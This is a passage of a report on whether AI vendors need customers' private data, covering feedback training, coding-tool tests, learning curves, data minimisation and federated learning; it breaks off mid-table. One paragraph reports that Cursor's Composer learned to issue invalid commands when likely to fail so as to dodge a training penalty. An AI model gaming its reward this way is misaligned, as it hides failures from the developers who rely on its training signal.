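In law and finance, how well a specialized model performs depends a lot on how recent its underlying general model is. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that legal models built on outdated general models did poorly. Its own newly trained model scored 0.689 on grounding answers in the law, against 0.644 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model on that measure. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents, and two models trained for finance scored well below the general models Qwen3-8B (40.0) and Qwen3-14B (43.2). The paper concludes that the base model largely determines how much fine-tuning can achieve.

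Specialist training has a clearer benefit for small models. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a legal model with 1.7 billion parameters that performs about as well as a general one with 8 billion. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) found several legal models that matched general ones four or five times their size. This matters to a law firm that wants to run a cheap model on its own machines, but it shows that the alternatives to specialist training cost more, not that they fail. It is also little evidence about the value of confidential files. According to the survey, Chinese work dominates the field partly because so much Chinese court data is public.

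### What models learn from their users

Vendors of chatbots and coding tools usually ask for records of people using the product, including the follow-up messages in which users complain, rephrase or give up, rather than for an archive. Most of the public research on such records relies on WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access.

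Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a neat way to learn from such follow-ups. Say a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and ask how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. If x is the conversation so far, o the user's next message and y a word of the answer, the training signal for that word is

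log [ p(y | x, o) / p(y | x) ].

Words that become less likely in hindsight get a negative signal, and training makes the model less likely to write them. When the user just changes the subject, the signal stays near zero.

Researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. Training on real conversations therefore helped modestly overall. The study compared the model before and after this training, so it can't show whether invented feedback would have worked as well.

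In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta team (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its unsatisfactory answers in light of users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. An AI judge, imitating individual users, compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5 percent of the time and the trained one 52.0 percent. In the control, the model was trained on rewrites it had made without seeing the complaints, and it won 46.3 percent of the time. So about 14 of the 19.5 points came from training on users' requests, and under 6 from their complaints.

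The control still used real people's requests, so it doesn't show what the model could have learned without user data. The same paper reports a rise from 26.5 to 31.8 percent on reasoning tests, but that gain came from simulated users, because there was no open dataset of real users working through hard problems.

Jin and colleagues also found that their method improved the model by only 2.5 points on raw logs, compared with 23.4 points when they filtered the logs for quality. Conversations from 1,268 users improved the model more than the same amount of data from ten users. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from diversity in a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The reward model was built from 186,000 WildChat examples and matched or beat those built from paid annotators' judgments. These results are good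 evidence for drawing on many users, but weak evidence for collecting everything each user writes.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, they asked GPT-4o-mini to write better answers to WildChat requests and trained the older model Vicuna-7B on them. When the new answers took users' complaints into account, Vicuna's score on a set of short handwritten questions rose from 6.09 to 6.86, but its score on a harder test built from real users' questions fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Training on answers to randomly chosen requests, written without the complaints, raised the harder score to 28.7. Praise was also risky to learn from, because in one collection of logs many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and users thanked it when it complied.

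Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, responded that the judges are partly at fault. They had models repair flawed answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. A larger model fixed 70 percent without the feedback and 89 percent with it, and a smaller one fixed 26 percent and 53 percent. In the cases where only the answer written with feedback solved the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one.

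A vendor could reasonably cite this result against an ablation that relied on an AI judge and found no benefit, but the result has weaknesses. The researchers counted a problem as solved if the new answer addressed the feedback, which favours the version that had read the feedback, and on the real conversations a human annotator's verdicts agreed only weakly with the automatic ones. They tested repairs to single answers and did not train a model. Their filter classified only 48 percent of the extracted feedback as relevant to other people asking the same question. The rest was personal, such as a request to make the pasta recipe vegan.

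Clicks are harder to interpret than complaints. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying, liking and sharing as biased signals of what users prefer, because a user has to like the answer and also bother to act, which many satisfied users don't.

### Coding assistants

The most direct commercial evidence comes from coding tools, where a company can count how often programmers keep a suggestion. GitHub and the AI code editor company Cursor have both published results from A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product at the same time, or from similar comparisons with an earlier version.

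| Product | Main training data described | Reported change from the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot next-edit suggestions, first update (April) | Editing sessions from internal volunteers | Shown 17.9% more often; acceptance rate up 10.0% |
| Copilot next-edit suggestions, latest update (November) | The same foundation, plus filtered and synthetic data | Shown 24.5% less often; acceptance rate up 26.5% |
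| Copilot code completions | Public and internal code, plus synthetic examples | Acceptance rate up 12%; 20% more accepted text kept |
| Cursor Tab | Live users' accepted and rejected suggestions | 21% fewer suggestions; acceptance rate up 28% |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | Live users' reactions | Edits that persist up 2.28%; dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13% |

Copilot's next-edit feature, which predicts the next change a programmer will make, is the best case here for real usage data. GitHub first trained it on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model did worse than a general model because finished changes don't record the order of edits, abandoned attempts or moments when the model should suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from staff volunteers, and the model trained on those was the first to beat the general models. Frontier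 models were accurate enough but too slow for an editor, so the strongest general model was not the right baseline.

So GitHub probably needed this type of data for that product, at least at that speed, but it did not need to get the data from customers, since volunteers supplied it. GitHub also found that a smaller, carefully selected set of sessions produced better models than a larger, less curated one. It did not publish how many volunteers took part or how many sessions it used.

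Acceptance rates can overstate the improvement in a model that makes fewer suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In its simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should show one only when p is above one quarter. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, so the number accepted was 0.79 × 1.28, or about 1.01, times the old number. Programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer bad ones. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the model got 28 percent better at writing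 code. By the same arithmetic, if GitHub counts acceptance per suggestion shown, its November update produced slightly fewer accepted suggestions than the version before it.

Cursor trains its other product, Composer, on live feedback. Composer writes and edits whole pieces of code, and its developers can train and release a new version about every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training at first ignored any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. The team fixed this, along with an incentive to ask questions instead of making risky edits. They report improvements of two or three percent, but give no sample size, margin of error or comparison with an outside model. Composer also became 10 percent faster in the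 same test, which could itself have pleased users.

When GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train on individual Copilot users' interactions, it gave less evidence than its engineers had published for other releases. It gave no figures for the gain from Microsoft employees' data. It also did not say whether acceptance rates fell in any language, whether the people accepting the suggestions were Microsoft staff or the public, or whether the comparison model differed only in the data.

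GitHub's earlier *The road to better completions* reports the 12 percent rise in acceptance from public code, internal code and synthetic examples, and doesn't mention training on customers' interactions. It also warns that chasing acceptance rates can favour short, simple suggestions. The March decision left out Copilot's business customers. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) promises to use the minimum personal data necessary but gives no figure for that minimum.

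### Where private data should matter most

Averages across a whole field can hide the places where a general model has little to go on. Unusual codes, rare events, dialects and recent changes are the obvious candidates. In each case, the vendor has to beat retrieval as well as the bare general model. If V is performance, the value of training is

V(retrieval and training) − V(retrieval alone).

Vendors often measure the benefit of training on private data by comparing the trained model with one that has no access to the data. This counts facts the model could have looked up as gains from training. Retrieving customers' records to answer a question still exposes them to the vendor's system, unless the customer runs it in-house, but it doesn't leave the records in a model that other customers use.

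**Codes and formats.** In *EHRStruct* (2025), a test on structured health records, general models scored only 50 to 60 at mapping clinical codes, on a scale where 50 is guessing. Most medical models failed to produce a valid answer at all, so training on general medical text had not solved the problem. A hospital with its own codes could first try giving the model the code list.

Layouts and labelling habits are harder to write down. In the 2023 test on finding names in financial agreements, GPT-4 scored 36.1 with no examples in its prompt and 56.7 with twenty, while the small model trained on similar documents scored 82.7. The examples closed a bit less than half of the gap, and they would probably close more with today's models. A vendor could still fairly argue that private data helps here if it tested that claim against a current model.

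**Rare events.** *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general frontier models outperformed specialised medical ones overall, and that every type of model was weaker in niche surgical fields than in common specialties such as gastroenterology. The paper attributes this weakness to the scarcity of niche material in general training text. Vendors make the same argument, and it is plausible, but the study did not test it by adding the missing cases and measuring again.

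*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested models on 4,844 questions from real meetings in which specialists discuss cancer patients. The best medical model only matched a general model with about a fifth as many parameters, and the researchers still concluded that models need further adaptation before doctors can use them. The models did worst when they had to discuss evidence or suggest clinical trials. Both tasks depend largely on finding the right document, so retrieval looks like the first thing to try. Retrieval helps less with a pattern that no document describes, such as a new type of fraud visible only across many banks' transactions. To detect that kind of pattern, the vendor needs to pool information in some form, though perhaps not the raw records.

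**Languages and dialects.** *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) is a useful test case because Finnish is a small language and clinical Finnish is smaller still. The models read each patient's record when answering a question. Models adapted to medicine or to Finnish did no better than general models of similar size.

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned general models on artificial questions and answers about German law, and the benefit remained when the models also received retrieved documents. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to use documents better, which retrieval alone does not do, and this training used no confidential files.

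Retrieval probably helps least with speech. If a speech recogniser mistranscribes a Glaswegian caller, giving it access to a manual won't make it more accurate. It needs recordings of people who speak like the caller, but it is unclear whether these must be customers' calls or could come from paid volunteers.

**Personal habits.** Jin and colleagues found that training a Llama model on users' conversations personalised it better than putting a summary of each user's preferences in the prompt. Adding the summary to the untrained model's prompt raised its personalisation score only from 38.2 to 39.8. Training raised the score to 54.6, and training plus the summary raised it to 62.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise found that training on a user's reactions matched or beat a written profile, although their users were simulated. The models in both studies were small, and larger ones tend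 to follow instructions better, so they may make better use of a summary in the prompt. A vendor that wants to train for this reason could keep each customer's adaptation separate, since one user's preference for short answers doesn't help a user who prefers long ones.

**Changes over time.** BloombergGPT's financial archive stopped at the end of July 2022, and *FinGPT* pointed out that finance models go out of date quickly and are expensive to retrain. When facts change, retrieval works much better than training, because a company can add this morning's prices or a new refund policy to a document store without changing the model. Training works better when people's behaviour changes, as when programmers adopt a new library and start accepting different suggestions. But a vendor that relies on this argument is asking for a continuing supply of data, which one successful trial on last year's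 records doesn't justify. The vendor would need to show how quickly its model gets worse without fresh data, and how much of that loss new public data, such as recently published code, would repair.

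## How much data is enough

A vendor can prove that customers' data improves its model and still ask for far more than it needs. The company with the speech app cut its recogniser's error rate from 30 to 22 percent with 5,000 volunteers' recordings, then wanted the other 395,000 in its archive. Its case for them depends on their marginal value, meaning how much an additional portion of data improves a model already trained on the rest. An ablation that compares all of the data with none of it doesn't measure this.

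### The learning curve

To estimate marginal value, a developer trains the same model on growing amounts of data and measures the error each time. The result is a learning curve, and a short formula often fits it well:

E(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training records and E(n) is the error rate on examples the model has not seen. The constant c is the error that would remain even with unlimited records of the same kind, perhaps because some recordings are too noisy for anyone to understand. The constant a sets how much error there is to remove, and b sets how quickly extra records remove it. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.05, the curve looks like this:

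| Records | Error rate | Average gain from each extra 10,000 records since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.3% | |
| 100,000 | 8.2% | 0.35 points |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6% | 0.018 points |

Each tenfold increase in the number of records halves the error above the 5 percent floor, so the model keeps improving. But a record added in the last step reduces the error about a twentieth as much as one added in the step before.

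A threshold turns the curve into a limit on collection. Suppose the customer and the vendor agree, before anyone trains anything, that collection should stop once another 10,000 records would lower the error by less than 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. At size n, one more record lowers the error by about a·b·n^(−b−1). Setting this equal to the threshold per record, t, gives

n* = (a·b / t)^(1/(1+b)).

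With a threshold of t = 0.001/10,000, the limit n* is about 96,000 records, so a vendor with a million would have to exclude about 90% of them. A threshold ten times smaller would raise the limit to about 564,000. The threshold therefore matters as much as the curve, and a vendor that chooses it after seeing the results can justify using almost any number of records.

The parties could instead agree on a target error rate. Reaching 8 percent takes about 119,000 records. No quantity of these records would bring the error down to 4 percent, so that target would require a better model or different data.

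The slope can also be used to estimate how much one customer's data reduces the error. In a pool of a million records, a customer with 1,000 of them lowers the error by about 0.0005 percentage points.

### From more data to better data

The belief that more data reliably helps owes much to research on language models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that performance improved along a smooth power law as they increased model size, training text and computing power. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that many large models had trained on too little text for their size. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on four times as much text as OpenAI's GPT-3, beat much larger models trained with a similar amount of computing.

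These scaling laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text, so a customer can't use them to judge whether a developer needs confidential records. They also assume that fresh text is always available, an assumption that later work dropped. It doesn't hold for health records, for example, which are so scarce compared with web text that developers have to train on the same ones repeatedly.

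Researchers also stopped treating all data as equally useful. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, lists several ways to select data, including removing duplicates, filtering for quality or relevance, and choosing a small set of examples that represents the rest. Careful selection helped both Jin and colleagues, who filtered their chat logs, and GitHub, which cut down its set of editing sessions.

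Training on a selected subset of records has limits as a privacy measure. According to Staab and colleagues, current methods need all the examples to choose among them, so the vendor still collects everything. People whose records are selected get no protection, and their risk may rise, because a developer that trains for the same time on fewer records repeats each one more often. That makes the model more likely to memorise them. A customer can avoid handing over every record by running the vendor's filter on its own machines and sending only the records that pass.

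### Epic's patient records

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) is the largest scaling study on patient records. It was run by Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to hospitals, and used the histories of 118 million adults from Epic's Cosmos database, which pools de-identified records from 310 health systems. The researchers turned each history into a sequence of tokens for diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and the passage of time. They then trained models to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word.

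The team tested ten model sizes between 2 million and 1 billion parameters. For each of four computing budgets C, they looked for the model size N and the number of training tokens D that gave the lowest prediction error. They found that

N ∝ C^0.520 and D ∝ C^0.512.

The exponents are almost equal, so a model twice as large should process about twice as many tokens. The best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. Larger models did better on nearly every clinical task. The largest scored 0.770 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, against 0.717 for the best model built for that one task. (The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a patient who will return above one who won't. Guessing scores 0.5.)

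D counts the tokens a model processes, including repeats, so a vendor would be wrong to cite this study as proof that it needs more patients. The training set held about 136 billion tokens and the largest model processed 1.7 trillion, so it went through the same patients about twelve times. The team did not compare a model trained on half of the patients with one trained on all of them. The study therefore supports larger models and longer training on the records Epic already had. New patients might well have improved the largest model more than a twelfth pass over the same ones, but the team did not test this.

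Epic's next model weakens the case for a fixed data requirement. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, repeated the scaling analysis and found that the best ratio had fallen from about 1,000 tokens per parameter to about 75. They credit better training settings and a better training script, although they had also changed how they encoded the records. At the old ratio, their 4.3-billion-parameter model would have needed 4.3 trillion tokens, but its first stage of training used 320 billion, about one pass through the data. So a vendor's estimate of how much data it needs partly reflects how well it trains its models, and a customer can reasonably ask when the vendor last tried to improve its training method.

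The new model used data from 191 million patients, including 49 million children. It scored 0.799 on predicting readmission, up from 0.772, and its errors in predicting laboratory values were 18 to 46 percent lower. It was slightly worse at predicting new asthma in adults. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of the new data from those of the larger model and the new training method.

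Other scaling studies on health records disagree about how much data a larger model needs. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) found exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.69 for tokens, which means a model twice as large needs about four times as many tokens. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) used a much smaller hospital dataset and found that gains levelled off beyond 28 million parameters, which it attributes to a shortage of data. A vendor therefore can't use an exponent measured on someone else's records to prove its own need for data.

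A customer would want an experiment that varies the number of patients. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, using records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They trained models on random samples of 10, 25 and 50 percent of 901,769 patients, and on all of them, and continued each run until the model stopped improving. For each amount of data, they used the best model size they had found. They then tested how well the models predicted the first onset of seven conditions, including dementia and heart failure.

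Using data from all the patients instead of 10 percent of them raised the average score from 0.755 to 0.780 for predictions two years ahead, and from 0.723 to 0.752 for five years. With all the patients, models larger than 144 million parameters did no better and sometimes did worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that getting data from more patients would probably help more than enlarging the model.

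This study is the best public evidence here for a vendor that wants more records. Adding about 812,000 patients raised the two-year score by 0.025. That gain might be worth having in a citywide screening programme, but it might not justify moving 812,000 people's histories to an outside company. The hospital system in this study did not face that choice because it was using its own patients' records.

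### A rule for when to stop

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, turned the legal principle of data minimisation into a procedure that estimates the learning curve while collection is under way:

1. Collect a small batch, such as 2 percent of the data available.
2. Train the model on subsets of different sizes from the data collected so far, and measure each version's error on examples set aside at the start.
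3. Fit a curve to the results and estimate its slope at the current size.
4. If the slope is below a threshold fixed in advance, stop. Otherwise, collect another batch.

The curve has three parts, each with its own power law. In the first, the model has too little data to be useful. In the second, it improves steadily, and in the third, it barely improves. The researchers argue that a company would struggle to call data "necessary" in the third part.

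They tested the method on people's ratings of films and local businesses, where the model had to predict ratings it had not seen. The table gives results for one threshold on the larger set of business ratings.

| How the stopping point was estimated | Share of data collected |
|---|---|
| From the full measured curve, which a real collector would not have | 42% |
| Three-part curve | 41% |
| Single power law with a floor, as in the formula above | 53% |
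| Single power law without a floor | 62% |
| The same, fitted only to the initial data | 73% |
| Power law with an added exponential decay | 25% |

The single power laws led to overcollection because they assume that the steady gains in the middle of the curve will continue. A limit calculated from the worked example's formula would therefore tend to be too generous to the vendor. Collection based on the curve with exponential decay stopped much too early, so neither the vendor nor the customer should choose the formula alone.

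Shanmugam and colleagues also tried collecting only the ratings that their software selected as most informative. This usually needed less data, but it took a great deal from a few users and worked poorly when the initial data left out some users or items. They recommend collecting random batches instead. They also warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data, so a regulator that accepts the vendor's curve still has to ask whether another model would need less.

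### A smaller dataset is not always a safer one

The stopping rule treats every record as equally sensitive. Ganesh and colleagues went further and asked which individual values in a dataset a company could do without. A lender may need one applicant's medical history but not another's, so deciding what to remove column by column can remove too much for some people and too little for others.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, express this as an optimisation problem. Let B be a grid with a row for each person and a column for each type of information, with a 1 for every value the company keeps. The task is to

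minimise the number of 1s in B, subject to L(B) − L(full) ≤ α.

L(full) is the error of a model trained on all the data, L(B) is the error of a model trained only on the values B keeps, and α is the largest loss of quality the company will accept. The problem has two levels because checking the condition for each candidate B requires training a new model. An exact solution is impractical, so the researchers fixed the number of values to keep, searched for the choice that gave the best model, and repeated this for different numbers.

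One test used records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. The researchers could cut the training data to 18.75 percent of its values with a 2 percent drop in accuracy, and to 6.25 percent with a 5 percent drop. They also ran the search for which values to keep five times from different random starting points, keeping a quarter of the values each time, and no two runs shared more than about 26 percent of the values they kept. Because very different selections worked about equally well, a vendor would struggle to argue that any particular value was indispensable.

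They then attacked the reduced datasets as a thief might, by trying to match each person to a row and by trying to fill in the missing values using public statistics. On a set of handwritten digit images, the matching attack still succeeded almost every time with most methods when only about 20 percent of the data remained. A few unusual values can be enough to identify a row. Filling in missing values also worked fairly well, because the remaining values were correlated with the missing ones.

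Removing whole rows at random reduced the risk in proportion to the number removed, since a thief can't find someone who isn't in the data. Removing whole columns did not reduce it proportionally. Results improved when the method also penalised values that were unusual or easy to guess from others. On the digits, one setting cut the matching risk by more than half with no extra loss of accuracy.

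These experiments used small datasets, and the matching attack favored the thief by assuming they already had everyone's complete original records. The method also requires the company to hold all the data before it decides what to delete, so it suits a vendor trimming an archive better than a customer deciding whether to hand one over. Still, a vendor that offers to take only a fifth of the fields has not necessarily removed four-fifths of the risk.

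Researchers have since tried to measure privacy directly. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), on software that detects unusual events in video, treats privacy and accuracy as competing goals and looks for the best available trade-offs between them. But Staab and colleagues found no standard datasets or measures for judging minimisation methods, so two vendors could both claim to have minimised their data and mean different things.

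Another successor, *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), cut the viewing and rating histories that recommender systems use to make suggestions. Large cuts were possible when the system only had to keep 98 percent of its performance, but keeping full performance made cutting much harder and heavily dependent on the model. The study covers data used after training, but it suggests that the amount of data that counts as necessary depends greatly on whether "just as effectively" in European law allows a small loss in performance.

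### What vendors can say in reply

Vendors can object that nobody can predict how a model will perform with more data than it has been trained on, and they have some evidence for this. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large collection of learning curves, found that the curves for particular learning methods are often irregular. Sometimes extra data makes a model worse, and sometimes the gains don't shrink steadily. A model that has stopped improving might therefore improve again with more data.

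But developers rely on extrapolation themselves. Nagarathnam and colleagues used small test runs to plan one that needed about a thousand times as much computing as the largest of them, and the finished model generally matched or beat its predecessor, as they had intended. The errors that Shanmugam's team found in the usual power laws also favoured collecting more data. So the objection is a good reason to collect in batches and measure again after each one. If a vendor believes its curve will turn upward again, it can ask for one more batch to check, rather than the whole archive.

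The objection that averages hide small groups is much stronger. Suppose 1 percent of the speech app's users have a rare impairment, and assume for simplicity that the recogniser learns about their speech only from their own recordings. A random sample of 100,000 recordings would include 1,000 of theirs, and on the curve from the worked example their error rate would be 17.6 percent. A sample of a million would include 10,000 of theirs and lower the rate to 11.3 percent. Their error rate would fall by 6.3 points, compared with only 1.6 for a typical user. A stopping rule based on the average would therefore end collection long before the recogniser worked decently for these users.

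This justifies collecting more data from the group, but not from everyone. In the example, 9,000 extra recordings from people with the rare impairment would help them as much as 900,000 chosen at random. The vendor should therefore draw a separate curve for each group that matters. Waxler and colleagues did not report results for subgroups, so their study can't show how many records a rare group needs.

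More data doesn't always close the gap between groups. Epic's newer model predicted sickle cell crises less accurately for children (scores of 0.820 to 0.847) than for adults (0.915), though it predicted asthma attacks about equally well for both. Readmission was hardest to predict for newborns, even though the training set included 11.3 million patients in that age group. In the experiments with ratings, predictions got worse for about 20 percent of users as the system collected more data. A vendor that says it needs more data to serve a small group should show that the model's error for that group is still falling as data is added.

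Finally, vendors say that they can't know which tasks their models will face. This is a reasonable technical argument for general-purpose models. Epic's 2025 models handled 78 tasks without separate training for any of them, and a limit based on one task could have excluded records that helped with the other 77. *Small Data Explainer* (2025) similarly favours using a relevant subset of the data only when someone can identify it.

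For a general model, a vendor can still plot how well the model predicts held-out records, or its average score on a varied set of tasks, against the number of people in the training data. Waxler and colleagues found that clinical performance improved predictably as their models got better at predicting the next event, and Gao and colleagues found a similar link. The model's general prediction error is therefore a usable stand-in for its performance on tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

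For personal data in Europe, the argument also conflicts with the law. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the GDPR, explains that the minimisation principle forbids companies from collecting as much personal data as possible in case it proves useful later. A company can collect more when a new task appears and it can show the need. A manufacturer can still give a vendor repair logs that contain no personal data for uses neither has yet imagined, but it would then be selling the right to those future uses and should price the logs accordingly.

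## Training without handing the data over

Evidence that 50,000 hospital records improve a vendor's model, and that 5,000 would be too few, doesn't show that the records must leave the hospitals. The fourth premise of a necessity claim is that training cannot go ahead unless the customer hands the data over, but a vendor can often send the model to the customer and train it there instead. This reduces accuracy somewhat and is more expensive and less convenient, so the premise holds only where those drawbacks are too great.

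### A private copy

In the simplest arrangement, the customer fine-tunes its own copy of a model inside its own systems. A hospital can download a model with published parameters, train it on the hospital's notes and keep the result. The notes stay in the hospital's systems, and no other customer uses the trained copy. A vendor with a closed model could allow the same arrangement by installing a copy on machines the hospital controls.

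Many vendors use the word "private" for a weaker arrangement, in which a customer's data trains only that customer's copy of the model. Venable describes these versions as common among enterprise AI providers and sometimes more expensive. They make it much less likely that another customer will extract the data, but a vendor that hosts the copy on its own servers still receives the records.

Training a private copy doesn't improve the vendor's shared model, so asking for one is a good way to find out why the vendor wants the notes. If it needs them to make the product work for this hospital, a private copy should be enough. If it refuses because the shared model wouldn't benefit, it wants the notes to improve that model and should defend that purpose instead. It may also have better reasons to refuse, since parameters on a customer's machines are easier to steal and somebody has to retrain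 every private copy whenever a better base model comes out.

Private copies suit large customers better than small ones. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals to compare models that each hospital had trained alone with models that the hospitals had trained together without sharing records. Training together raised the average AUROC (a ranking score on which guessing gets 0.5) by 0.06 for a neural network, but by only 0.002 for a logistic regression, a much simpler model. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients (the smallest had 86). A large hospital could therefore reasonably train alone, while a small one needs to learn from other hospitals' patients, though not necessarily by obtaining their records.

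### Federated averaging with three hospitals

The Brazilian hospitals used federated learning, in which the data stays with its holders and only model updates go to a coordinator. Sharing summary statistics would expose even less, but *Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction* explains that these statistics lose each patient's trajectory and can't support a joint predictive model.

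Google researchers published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. The coordinator sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains the model for a while on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends back its changed parameters.
4. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and starts the next round with the result.

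If hospital k has n_k of the n patients and ends its training with parameters w_k, the new shared model is

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 0.50.

| Hospital | Patients | Parameter after local training | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| C | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

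The contributions add up to 0.58, and all three hospitals start the next round from that value. Training a real model repeats this arithmetic for millions or billions of parameters over many rounds.

### What the updates give away

The coordinator never receives a record, but it receives numbers that the hospitals calculated from records. In an unlucky case, it can work backwards.

Suppose a logistic regression predicts death from a patient's age. When the model trains on one patient, its weight for age changes in proportion to (p − y) × age, where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. Its constant term changes in proportion to p − y. If the model predicted a 30 percent risk for a 72-year-old who died, these two values are −50.4 and −0.7. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to get the patient's age. If the model also used other inputs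 from the patient's record, the same division would recover them.

When an update covers a thousand patients, the division gives only a blend of their ages. Updates from neural networks are harder to reverse, but in 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han at MIT reconstructed training images and sentences from updates computed on small batches. The risk is therefore greatest for small hospitals that send updates often.

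Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Say A and B agree on 7.31, A and C on 2.50, and B and C on 4.20:

- A sends 0.36 + 7.31 + 2.50 = 10.17
- B sends 0.12 − 7.31 + 4.20 = −2.99
- C sends 0.10 − 2.50 − 4.20 = −6.60

The coordinator sees three meaningless numbers, but they still add up to 0.58. Working systems use much larger random numbers and can recover if a hospital drops out halfway. The protection is weak with only three participants, because A and B could subtract their combined contributions from the total to get C's. It is much stronger with hundreds of participants.

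Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the finished model from leaking training data. If the model has memorised a sentence from a patient's notes, every hospital that receives the model can extract that sentence.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal about any one record. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

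Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record. Epsilon (ε) limits the difference in likelihood, and a smaller value means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including the record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

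Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient's file was in the training data. After studying a model trained at ε = 2, they could be at most about 88 percent sure. If they had started at one in a thousand, they could reach at most about seven in a thousand.

Developers usually do this by calculating the change each record in a batch would make to the model's parameters, and shrinking that change if its length exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, a change of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). They add up the resulting changes, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the model with the total. Since no record can contribute more than the limit, the noise can hide any single record's contribution.

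For a given limit, the noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch, so it matters less in large batches. Large batches are easy for a company with a web-sized corpus but hard for a clinic with 2,000 patients.

In a federated project, the coordinator can add noise after combining the updates, or each participant can add noise to its own update before sending it. Having participants add it requires less trust in the coordinator but generally needs more noise in total. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* (2021) covers eight published health studies, with 159 to 53,423 participants each, that researchers redid with federated learning, including versions with both kinds of noise. Overall, the federated results were on par with the centralised ones.

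### What privacy cost VaultGemma

For language models, the clearest measurement of what differential privacy requires comes from *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), which describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Each update drew on about 518,000 stretches of text, and the training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

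The team compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
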